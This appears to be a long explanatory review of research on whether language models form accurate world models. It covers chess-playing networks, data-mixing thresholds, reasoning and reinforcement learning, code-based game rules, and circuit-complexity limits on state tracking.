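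Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single image. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred such networks by choosing images they liked from a set of 15. A program then randomly changed the chosen networks to produce the next set. One line of breeding produced an image of a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout, gave it random weights and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull.

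The two images look the same, but the networks produce them differently. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons handle the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two halves match only in the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the image in meaningless ways. Both networks have the same layout, so a shortage of weights does not explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast in two other images, and it persisted when they used more conventional neurons or looked at combinations of neurons.

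A fractured rule, learned as many separate pieces, would explain illegal moves better than a shortage of weights would. If a network learns how knights move separately for each of the 64 squares, it learns each version of the rule from only some of the examples, and the version for a rarely used corner square from very few. The local rules in Othello-GPT fit this description, which suggests too little compression rather than too much.

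The skull result may not extend to language models. The skull network trains on every pixel it will have to draw, and nothing in its training rewards it for using the match between the halves. A language model has to predict new text, and its training text far exceeds what it can memorise. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, predictions for unfamiliar text began to improve only once the training set exceeded the network's capacity. They offer one possible explanation, that a network without room to memorise examples separately has to share information between them. If so, a shortage of weights would push a network towards general rules.

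How the networks were made also matters. People bred the Picbreeder networks over many generations without a fixed target, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that this is generally a better way to train networks. They also stress that networks trained by small adjustments to their weights need not be fractured. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) extends the comparison to forgetting, where a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones, but it again relies on Picbreeder networks.

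Their first example from a language model concerns GPT-3, released in 2020. When asked how many things someone has if they have 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 all three times. When asked the same about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it used different mechanisms for the two sums. But it might have used one mechanism for both, which worked less well with animals, and two questions are too few to tell. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such signs can fade or disappear in larger models, but reply that the internal fracture may remain, as it does in the flawless skull. In that case, correct answers could never refute the hypothesis, so testing it requires looking inside the model.

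Feucht and colleagues found mixed results when they studied arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. The model uses the same neurons for addition across several subjects, a kind of sharing that is often missing according to the hypothesis, but it apparently has no general mechanism for cycles.

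## Does training on everything make each model worse?

Even if a network has enough weights to represent the rules of chess, training may use those weights for other things. libraryofbabel's other explanation for imperfect world models was that developers train language models as generalists. More precisely, the claim is that a network trained on chess games and every other kind of text will model chess less accurately than a network with the same number of weights trained only on chess games.

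Training on everything could make a model worse at chess in three ways. Other text may take up weights that the model would otherwise use for chess. It may also take up training steps, leaving fewer for chess games. Or two domains may require conflicting changes to the same weights, since "bishop" means a priest in most texts and a piece in a chess book. More weights would help in the first case, more training in the second, and a clear signal of the domain in the third. When Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen, their chess-playing language model, they gave every kind of piece and every square a new token, partly to avoid interference from such unrelated meanings.

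### Thresholds for rare knowledge

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies, like those Allen-Zhu and Li used, with educational web text. They trained networks with 70 million weights on 320,000 biographies and networks with 410 million weights on 1.28 million, then tested them on facts such as a person's birth city. The smaller networks recalled almost nothing until biographies made up more than 30% of the training text. The larger ones recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the text, but recalled about 80% of the facts when the share was 40%. When they kept the mixture constant and used larger networks, recall also jumped, from near zero to more than 60%.

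A lack of repetition does not explain these thresholds. With biographies at 20% of the text, Gu and colleagues trained a small network sixteen times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but it still recalled almost nothing. A lack of total capacity does not explain them either. If each biography contains about 47 bits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, 320,000 biographies contain 15 million bits, about a tenth of what 70 million weights can store at 2 bits each.

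Gu and colleagues compare the network to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items worth most for the space they fill. A network that minimises its average loss should likewise use each bit of capacity where it reduces the loss most. Biographies are worth learning only if

r · p > (1 − r) · |F′(M)|

Here r is the share of biographies in the training text, and p is how often a particular fact comes up within them. F(M) is the lowest loss on web text that a network can reach with capacity M. F′(M) is the slope of F, so |F′(M)| is how much one more bit of capacity would lower that loss.

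A made-up example shows why this produces a threshold. Suppose the n-th block of capacity used for web text lowers the loss by 100/n² points, while every block used for biographies lowers it by 1 point. The first ten blocks then go to web text, so a network with eight blocks learns no biographies, and one with fifteen uses five blocks for them. If biographies become half as common, each of their blocks lowers the loss by only half a point, and the first fourteen blocks go to web text. A network with twelve blocks would then go from using two blocks for biographies to using none.

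If the loss on web text falls in proportion to M^−α, the theory also predicts how common a fact must be for a network to learn it:

f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues tested this on 10,000 biographies that appeared with very different frequencies. They predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the loss on web text and measured 1.15. An exponent of 1.15 means that doubling the number of weights lets a network learn facts less than half as common. They found a similar trend in open models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often a fact appears in the training text.

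The agreement supports the knapsack account, but that account assumes an ideal learner. A real network might instead learn a biography and then forget it while training on web text, and this forgetting would also get worse as biographies became rarer.

The same group also tested a rule, which is closer to a world model than a list of birthdays is. They replaced every document containing the word "slope" in a collection of mathematical web pages with worked examples of the slope between two points, then mixed the result with web text. The slope is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), and coordinates from 0 to 99 give 99 million possible questions. The networks again learned the task only above certain sizes and mixing ratios. An ideal compressor would have learned such a short rule early. Either the rule takes much more room in a network than on paper, or the networks had trouble finding it.

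The harm from mixing also depends on how people arrange the data. A model with 410 million weights recalled almost none of the biographies when the mix included all 1.28 million. When Gu and colleagues kept only 56.25% of them, so that each appeared more often, recall rose to 40% of the original set, but it fell back to almost nothing when they kept 62.5%. With real biographies from Wikipedia, adding short summaries of the key facts helped models learn up to twenty times as many facts.

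### Junk text and labels

Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on useful biographies mixed with seven times as much "junk" text. The table compares the useful knowledge these networks stored with the baseline of about 1 bit per weight, which networks stored when trained on each fact 100 times without junk.

| Presentations of each useful fact | Label on useful text | Useful knowledge stored, relative to 100 presentations without junk |
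|---|---|---|
| 100 | no | 1/20 |
| 300 | no | 1/3 |
| 600 | no | 2/3 |
| 1,000 | no | about 3/4 |
| 100 | yes | 1/2 |

Longer training made up for most of the lost knowledge, which suggests that junk and useful facts compete for training steps. Still, among networks that saw each fact 1,000 times, those trained without junk stored about 2 bits per weight, about 2.6 times as much useful knowledge as those trained with it.

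The label was a special token at the start of every useful text, like a web address at the top of a page. It reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 without any extra weights or training. Most of the loss at 100 presentations therefore probably came from the network's difficulty in telling which text was worth memorising. Game records should suffer less from this, because chess notation already marks them as chess.

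### More tasks, fewer solutions

Breadth may also improve a model. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, with pictures and texts as different shadows of the same world.

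Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to predict legal moves can treat two positions as the same if they allow the same moves, and Vafa and colleagues found Othello networks that tended to do this. If the network also has to predict the winner or a commentator's remarks, it has to tell such positions apart, so every added task rules out some shortcuts. But a small network may not have room for a representation that serves all the tasks, and Huh and colleagues expect representations to converge as networks grow.

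To measure similarity, they find the k nearest neighbours of each item in two networks' activations and calculate

similarity = average over items i of |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

where N₁(i) and N₂(i) are the two sets of neighbours. If the networks agree on three of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours, that photograph scores 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models that processed pictures from Wikipedia with language models that processed the captions. Language models that predicted text better were more similar to the vision models. But better models also tend to be larger and to have more training data, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of breadth.

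Later work has also questioned the measurements. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between performance and similarity appears only with this nearest-neighbour measure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes the results in Gröger and colleagues' *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) to suggest that some of the similarity may reflect chance correlations, which can arise more easily in larger models. It adds that correlations alone cannot settle what a representation is about, since the same activations may correlate with several different things in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations resemble each other but rejects the Platonic reading, arguing that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so other representations cannot converge to it.

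Even if the hypothesis is right, similar models can share the same mistakes. The hypothesis gives a reason to expect broad training to remove some shortcuts, but not to produce a sound model of chess.

### Skills that need other skills

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) provides more direct evidence of a benefit. It extends the artificial task that Michaud had used to study the order in which networks learn skills. Each input contained 64 random bits. In each of four simple tasks, a network had to compute whether the sum of four particular bits was odd or even, with a different set of four for each task. In the composite task, it had to compute whether the sum of all sixteen of those bits was odd or even.

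None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite task learned it within two billion examples. Another 40 networks with the same design were trained on all five tasks in equal proportion, and 27 of them learned the composite task, typically within 200 million examples, although only a fifth of their examples came from it.

The composite task is hard to learn directly because knowing any fifteen of the sixteen bits reveals nothing about the answer, so a partial solution barely reduces the network's error. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose the four used in a simple task. A network that has learned the simple tasks only has to combine four results. For example, if the four sums are odd, even, odd and even, the total is even. Networks with two hidden layers were faster and somewhat more reliable than networks with one, which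 fits this explanation.

In this case, adding tasks helped a network of fixed size, so broader training does not always make each skill worse. However, the added tasks were exact components of the difficult one. Chess books and puzzles might help a language model learn chess in this way, but there is no such reason to expect recipes to help. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text.

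Michaud and colleagues also tried to turn a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, into a smaller specialist for Python code. Removing part of the network and training the rest on Python worked better than training a new network of similar size on the same amount of Python. This comparison doesn't count the training that produced the general model, and they say their training settings were probably not the best possible.

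After enough further training, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python. The model therefore does not seem to store its knowledge of Python in a separate set of neurons. If domains share much of the same network, adding one should require fewer weights than building a separate network for it.

### A chess specialist without search

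Specialist models still play much better chess than generalists. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks of up to 270 million weights on positions from 10 million Lichess games. The chess engine Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion examples. Given a position and a move, the network predicts Stockfish's estimate. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and chooses the one with the highest predicted value. Unlike Stockfish, it does not search through possible replies.

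| | Weights | Puzzles solved | Lichess rating against computer programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest specialist | 9 million | 88.9% | 2054 |
| Largest specialist | 270 million | 95.4% | 2299 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | 66.5% | 1755 |

The largest specialist reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games, which is grandmaster level and almost 600 points above its rating against programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap. For example, people resign in lost positions while programs play on, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical errors more severely. Memorisation does not explain the network's success, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

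These figures are evidence against the idea that generalists have too few weights to play strong chess. The largest specialist would fit in less than 0.03% of the weights of a trillion-weight network.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of breadth, because the specialist had several other advantages. It received the position directly, whereas gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had to work it out from the moves. Its training data included Stockfish's evaluations of both good and bad moves, while a game record shows only the moves someone played. It also chose from a list of legal moves, so its results do not show whether it had learned the rules. When it rated all five of its best moves as almost certain to win, Stockfish could choose among them, to keep the network from switching between winning plans.

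### Queen

Queen uses a separate network for chess, so chess does not compete with other tasks for weights. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a 240-million-weight chess network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project, to SmolLM3-3B, a small general-purpose language model with little or no training on chess. Leela's networks learn by playing against themselves with the help of search (*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, 2026), so Queen's chess network did not depend on human game records.

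The connection consists of extra attention layers, with about 470 million weights, that let the language model draw on successive layers of the chess network as it writes. Bhaskar and colleagues first froze both networks and trained only the connection and the new chess tokens, using questions about where the pieces stand and which moves are legal, both now and up to eight moves later. On new questions, the model located pieces correctly 99.97% of the time in current and future positions. It was right about moves and captures 98.97% of the time in the current position and 96.07% in future ones.

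Bhaskar and colleagues next trained the model on about 8,400 explanations of chess positions by GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought it to a rating of 1782. In each of seven further rounds, the model analysed the positions after three promising moves, and another language model combined these analyses into an explanation of the original position. They then trained the first model on the explanations that Stockfish's evaluations supported. The final version, Queen, reached 2697, about 500 points above the best general-purpose model they tested.

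Queen is still weaker than the chess network inside it, which is rated 2987 according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen chose a different move from the chess network 53.8% of the time, so it does not simply repeat the network's choices.

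To see which parts mattered, the group removed one part at a time and tested the model right after its training on GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations, before the seven rounds of improvement.

| Version at this early stage | Rating | Tactical puzzles in which the first move was not a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Written list of pieces instead of the chess network | 514 (lost all 32 games) | 9.7% |
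| Chess network kept, training on board questions skipped | 514 (lost all 32 games) | 1.3% |

The calculation gives a rating of 514 to a model that loses every game, so the rating does not measure how weak these versions are. Novaknown subtracts 514 from 2697 and concludes that removing the chess network lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points, but this compares the final model with an early version. The like-for-like drop is from 1782 to 514. Nobody reports how a model without the chess network would do after the later rounds.

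The version that used the written list had the complete position and also trained on the board questions, so it had the necessary information but could not turn it into good moves. The other reduced version shows that a strong chess network does not help until the language model has learned to interpret it.

These tests are weak evidence about whether general training makes a model of chess worse, because they compare a small language model trained on very little chess with a network trained only on chess. Larger general-purpose models play far better when given the position as text, so the text format alone does not explain the small model's poor play.

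### Can breadth explain illegal moves?

Both of these strong specialists learned from more than game records. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) distinguishes networks that learn from positions annotated by a chess program from those that learn only from lists of moves. This difference may affect playing strength more than whether a network is narrow or broad. Karvonen's networks, which learned only from lists of moves, were far weaker than either specialist. They were apparently also weaker than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, although the rating scales differ and that model was probably much larger.

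Generalist training cannot fully explain illegal moves, because the networks that Balogh and Jelasity tested were trained only on chess and were still unsound. A generalist may not see far fewer games, either. By the earlier estimate, ten trillion tokens of general text would contain about 12 million games, compared with 16 million in Balogh and Jelasity's largest collection.

Training on many subjects could still add errors, most likely in the rarest parts of a domain. Gu and colleagues expect their thresholds to apply to individual facts and procedures as well as to whole subjects. A generalist might therefore learn how knights move but not when a pawn can be promoted to one, even if a specialist of the same size would learn both. To measure this effect, researchers would have to train two identical networks on the same games, add other text to the training of only one, and count the illegal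 moves each makes. They would also have to repeat the test with more weights, longer training and labelled games to find out which kind of competition caused the extra errors.

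## Can reasoning, further training or tools repair an imperfect model?

A chatbot that loses track of a chess game could write the position down. On Hacker News, Kreinin said he thought the chatbot in his chess conversation should have either tracked the pieces or asked him to "list the position after every move". Another reader expected reasoning models to write the position down without being asked, in their chain of thought, which is the text they produce before answering. This text doesn't change the model's weights, but it gives the model more input to use in its answer.

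### Writing the position down

Suppose a model reads the moves e2e4, d7d5, e4d5, d8d5, b1c3 and d5a5, and has to identify which piece moved last. Three different pieces have stood on d5. The model has to find the latest move to d5, trace it back to d8, and identify the piece that starts there as the black queen. Each step depends on the one before, and tracing a piece that has moved ten times may take ten steps. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many of these steps it can perform for each token.

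| Move | What the model looks up on the last written board | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| e2e4 | white pawn on e2 | white pawn on e4 |
| d7d5 | black pawn on d7 | black pawn on d5 |
| e4d5 | white pawn on e4 | white pawn on d5, black pawn gone |
| d8d5 | black queen on d8 | black queen on d5, white pawn gone |
| b1c3 | white knight on b1 | white knight on c3 |
| d5a5 | black queen on d5 | black queen on a5 |

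With a written board, the model looks up one square, usually changes two and copies the rest. This splits one long calculation into six short ones, and the model can use all its layers for each. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) cites 2025 research that describes this as moving computation from the layers into the context.

But a mistake on the written board carries over to every later board. If each update is right 99% of the time and nothing corrects the mistakes, only 45% of games still have a correct board after 40 moves by each side. At 99.9% accuracy per update, 92% do.

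*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested language models on three tasks that require little except tracking a state. GPT-4 and Llama 3 could do this, especially with a chain of thought, but older models understood the tasks and still often failed after a certain number of steps. Longer sequences remain a problem even for models trained to write out their steps. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained models on sequences with few updates and tested them on sequences with up to 100. In one task, the models had to track a single bit through a series of flips. A model that carried an internal "thinking state" forward as it read did better on the longer sequences than one that used a chain of thought.

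Writing the state down also fails if the model can't correctly update it even once. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, gave six small language models a chess position and one to five legal moves, and asked for the resulting position. All six scored 0%. That score may overstate the failure, because the notation also records castling rights and move counts, and a single wrong entry may have made the whole answer wrong. Training can teach this skill, since the language model in Queen learned to locate pieces up to eight moves ahead almost without error, though it could draw on a chess network.

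In another experiment, writing the state gave no consistent benefit. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion weights, to plan how to stack blocks and deliver packages by air. Some versions wrote only the actions, and others also wrote the complete state after each one. The versions that wrote only actions reached the goal in 97 to 100% of test problems, so the others had little room to do better, and several did much worse. In one delivery test, 97% of the plans contained only valid actions and 3% contained a wrong state, but just 5% got the packages to the right place. Training on more plans raised the average success rate of the versions that wrote states to 97%, so the longer texts may have taken more training to learn.

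### Worked examples

A model can also have a usable representation but make little use of it. Matsutani and colleagues found this in the experiment with unfamiliar grids. Worked examples improved the models' answers, even though probes could read the grid equally well without the examples.

In that experiment, each position on a grid is named after a fruit. The prompt lists the fruits along a random walk of 48 to 80 steps, gives a few pairs of fruits that lie two positions apart in one direction, and asks which fruit lies two positions from another fruit in that direction. Each worked example repeats the whole exercise with its answer, but with the fruits rearranged so that the model can't copy the answer. Accuracy rose as the researchers added examples, up to 32, though the later ones helped less. Examples from grids of a different shape also helped.

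The examples changed where the activations encoded the grid. A probe trained on activations from prompts with examples could not decode the grid from prompts without them, and the activations had shifted almost at right angles to the directions the probe used. The models also attended relatively more to the walk and less to the instructions. Matsutani and colleagues take this to mean that the examples move the map to a place where later layers can read it. Erasing the map did more damage when the prompt included examples, which supports this interpretation, but they say that the models only partly used the map and that shortcuts, such as ruling out candidate answers, also contributed.

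The same kind of prompt improved results on Othello, web tasks and the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. The researchers examined activations only in the grid task, so the other gains may have a different cause. The weights don't change, so the improvement lasts only while the examples stay in the prompt. Examples also cannot help a model use a map it never formed.

Further training may also sometimes help a model use an ability it already has. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that training models to follow instructions improved their explicit tracking of people and things in stories but not their implicit tracking. The researchers conclude that the models already had the underlying ability.

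### Training on checked answers

libraryofbabel put more weight on reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. A common version, called group relative policy optimisation, has the model make several attempts at the same problem and gives each a score r. In its simplest form, it then calculates

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

where G is the number of attempts. It makes attempt i more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if Aᵢ is negative. If two attempts out of eight solve a puzzle and score 1, the average is 0.25, so each success gets 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that puzzle.

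Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score millions of attempts quickly and reliably, as in chess, programming and mathematics with definite answers. It also penalises illegal moves far more than text prediction does, since one illegal move in a chess puzzle can lose the entire reward. No program can score essays or advice as reliably. Developers can use another language model as the judge, but training then also rewards mistakes the judge misses.

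A model must sometimes succeed before reinforcement learning can help it. With eight attempts, a model that solves a puzzle 20% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, while a model that solves it 0.1% of the time has only a 0.8% chance.

Hwang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three models with 3 to 8 billion weights on 19,200 chess positions from puzzles. The prompt gave the position and the legal moves. When only the best move earned a reward, two of the three models failed completely. Results were generally better when every move earned a reward based on the chance of winning, as estimated by Ruoss and colleagues' largest specialist network. But accuracy levelled off at 25 to 30%, compared with 60 to 80% for human experts. Training two of the models beforehand on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 made their reasoning more thorough but did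 not raise this limit. Hwang and colleagues attribute the limit to a lack of chess in the models' original training, which they think reinforcement learning alone may not make up for.

Later work supports the diagnosis but suggests that further training can fill the gap. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) started from a version of one of the same models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. They trained it first on 120 million tokens, mostly moves chosen by a chess program, and then with reinforcement learning. The resulting model surpassed gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI, on several chess tasks. It also made fewer false statements about the board in its reasoning, although the reward depended only on its answers. They did not use Hwang and colleagues' puzzles, so the two results are hard to compare directly. In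 complete games their model played poorly against o3, possibly because its training positions came mainly from the middle and end of games.

The kind of text also mattered. Accurate prose descriptions of a search through possible moves made the model worse. After brief training, a small test model could predict 71% of the tokens in these descriptions with near certainty, because most of the text was stock phrases. The figure was 24% for bare sequences of good moves, which take some grasp of the position to predict.

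Models trained to give a single best move played well after reinforcement learning, but their written reasoning often had little to do with the move they chose. The reasoning of models trained on sequences of several moves matched their choices more often. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that these models learned from the sequences how positions change. They did not examine activations, and they used another language model to judge whether the reasoning matched. Still, the mismatch suggests that a model may not use the reasoning it writes out.

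Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the role of earlier training more systematically. They trained networks with 5 million to 1 billion weights on games played by humans, then on written-out continuations, and finally on puzzles with reinforcement learning. The better a network had predicted the human games, the better it solved puzzles after the final stage, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. A language model with 1 billion weights showed a similar pattern in mathematics.

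On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the network already rated as likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. After this training, the networks solved more puzzles on the first attempt, but the share that the larger networks solved at least once in 16 attempts barely rose and sometimes fell.

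These results measure how well models choose good moves, not how well they represent the board. Shen and colleagues compared probabilities only among legal moves, and Hwang and colleagues listed the legal moves in the prompt. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) separates the two skills in a small test of 100 positions.

| Training | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish | False claims of checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|
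| Imitation only | 38% | 9–10% | 28 |
| Written reasoning and reinforcement learning | 52% | 9–10% | 0 |
| Internal reasoning without reinforcement learning | 48% | 9–10% | 19 |
| Internal reasoning and reinforcement learning | 61% | 9–10% | 0 |

In internal reasoning, the model passes activations instead of words from one step to the next. Reinforcement learning made the models follow the rules more often but did not help them find the best move. With only 100 positions, the difference between 52% and 61% could be due to chance. Even the best version chose an illegal move in more than a third of positions.

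### Planners that fail on larger problems

Emami and colleagues examined the internals of their planners after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples from one domain. They compared three sources of plans for stacking three to five blocks: random walks, which are sequences of valid actions whose last state becomes the goal; random walks that never return to an earlier state; and efficient plans from a planning program. The table gives the results for versions that wrote only actions.

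| Training plans | Valid actions all ranked above invalid ones | Goals reached, 3–5 blocks | 6 blocks | 8 blocks | 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks without repeated states | 36% | 99% | 53% | 6% | 0% |
| Efficient plans | 9% | 100% | 59% | 14% | 6% |

Linear probes distinguished valid from invalid actions almost perfectly in all three cases, and still worked well with six to ten blocks. The model trained on efficient plans therefore encoded which actions were valid, but its output probabilities hardly reflected this, much like the unused maps in the grid experiment. In the model trained on random walks, state probes detected perfectly whether the robot arm was empty. They were much less accurate about how the blocks were stacked, which is most of what a planner needs to know. Rarer facts are also harder to train a probe on, so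 some of that difference may come from the probes.

The model trained on random walks was best at ranking valid actions and worst at reaching goals on larger problems. With six blocks, 72% of its plans contained only valid actions, but none reached the goal. Its training plans were at most five actions long, so it had probably learned what it could do next but not how to work towards a distant goal. Fine-tuning produced nearly perfect plans within the range of the training data. The rules for stacking blocks are the same for five blocks as for ten, yet fine-tuning produced, at best, only part of a model that also works outside that range. In chess, changing the training objective to keep the board readable by a probe barely made networks more reliable.

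### Rules written as a program

A language model can also rely on a program to apply a game's rules and track the current position. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a description of a game's rules and records of five games played with random moves. Gemini wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, updates the position after each move, and determines when the game is over and who has won. An automatic test ran the program on every step of the five recorded games and sent any errors back to Gemini to fix, for up to 500 rounds. During play, a search procedure used the finished program to simulate 1,000 continuations before each move.

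The researchers tried this on ten games, including four they invented so that Gemini could not have seen them in training. The opponent was Gemini itself, which had the same rules and records but chose its moves directly. The program with search beat Gemini in all five games without hidden information. In the five with hidden information, it beat or tied Gemini in four and lost only at Hand of War, one of the invented games.

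Search accounts for part of this advantage, so a better measure of the programs' quality is to compare them with the true rules under the same search procedure. In the games without hidden information, neither the programs nor the true rules gave clearly stronger play, so Gemini's programs were about as useful as correct ones.

The method also fails in ways that trained networks do. The program for the bargaining game passed every test on the recorded games but got about 1.7% of the steps in new games wrong. Five random games may never reach the situations where a rare rule matters. The program for gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring stage, still failed many of its tests after 500 rounds and got only about three quarters of the steps in new games right. It still beat Gemini, because Gemini played very badly and often failed to make a valid move.

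A correct program applies the same rule to every square. A wrong one is often easier to repair than a network, because people can read it and find the faulty line. But the method requires rules that someone can state and a position that a program can store, so it suits board games much better than social situations such as office politics.

By the definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, which is based on the state of the world being represented in a network's activations, the world model used to play the game belongs to the program rather than to Gemini. During a game, the program stores the position in its variables and its search never has to call Gemini, so it would play exactly the same without Gemini.

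Gemini's contribution was different, but not trivial. To turn the rules of an invented game into working code, it had to represent how moves change the position in general, at least well enough to write it down. Othello-GPT has roughly the opposite strengths. It tracks particular positions well but apparently has no compact rule for how they change. Similarly, a person who writes a chess program understands the rules, even if she loses track of the pieces when playing blindfold. Whether the model of the game belongs to Gemini or to the program matters little to someone who only wants the combined system to play well. It does matter for predicting what Gemini will do without the program, and Gemini's direct play is a better guide to that than the program is.

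### Learning during use

libraryofbabel considered the inability to learn on the job the biggest limitation of language models, because a network with fixed weights can never build a good model of an unfamiliar code base. Another user, red75prime, pointed out that people don't have a consistent world model at all times either. They seem to have one because they notice errors, correct them, remember the corrections and use them the next time. Language models, this user argued, lack the last steps.

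The concession goes slightly too far. In the grid experiment, the models used activations alone to form a map of a place they had never encountered. A model can also keep notes, or write a program like those for the games and correct it when it fails. Lehrach and colleagues could have updated their programs during play, but finished them beforehand for efficiency and list learning during play as future work. These methods store what a model has learned outside its weights, which are the same at the start of each session even after a thousand hours on a code base. Activations are lost when the text leaves the context, and notes help only if the model rereads them and uses them well.

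Developers can change the weights between sessions. libraryofbabel suggested reinforcement learning on the code base itself, but expected it to be expensive and hard to set up. Matsutani and colleagues point to a growing body of work from 2026 in which models see their earlier attempts and the outcomes, try again, and then train on the results. In one version, self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher so that what it learned from the context can pass into its weights.

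This would turn learning on the job into repeated rounds of training, with the same difficulties. The model would need a reliable way to tell which attempts were right, or it would learn its own mistakes. Updating the weights for one code base may also damage what they store about other things. The weights were fixed before testing began in all the experiments described here, so the concession still holds for these systems.

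## Do imperfect world models set a limit on capability?

Kreinin says that language models will "never" manage certain things. In a footnote to *LLMs aren't world models*, he explains that he means it in the way that y = ax + b will never represent a parabola, because its graph is a straight line whatever the values of a and b. Just as another equation fits the parabola, another kind of machine learning may succeed where language models fail. libraryofbabel, by contrast, saw no natural limit.

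To argue that imperfect world models limit capability, one has to show that some tasks require an accurate world model and that language models cannot acquire one. They might be unable to acquire one because they cannot compute the state of the world, because their examples don't contain enough information to determine the rules, or because their training doesn't reward accuracy enough. Only the first reason would match Kreinin's comparison with a straight line.

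### What one pass can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do many computations in parallel within each layer but only a fixed number of steps in a row for each token, however long the text is. Computer scientists model this as a circuit of fixed depth. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve if the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length and each gate can check whether at least k of its inputs are on. Earlier work had proved that a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length.

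Such a circuit can track a light switch through any number of flips, because it only has to count the flips and check whether the total is odd. Tracking five balls lined up in a row through a list of swaps, such as "swap 1 and 3, swap 3 and 5", is harder because the order of the swaps matters. This puzzle is one of the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer. If fixed-depth circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in NC¹.

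*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) turns the puzzle into chess. A black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8 stand for the five balls. Six black moves swap the pieces on a8 and c8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1.

| Black's move | Rook | Queen from c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a8 | c8 |
| a8a7 | a7 | c8 |
| c8c6 | a7 | c6 |
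| a7c7 | c7 | c6 |
| c6a6 | c7 | a6 |
| c7c8 | c8 | a6 |
| a6a8 | c8 | a8 |

Similar sequences swap the other pairs. Any method that always finds where the rook ends up can also solve the ball puzzle, so tracking a chess board is at least as hard. A fixed-depth transformer therefore cannot track the board for move lists of unlimited length, unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class.

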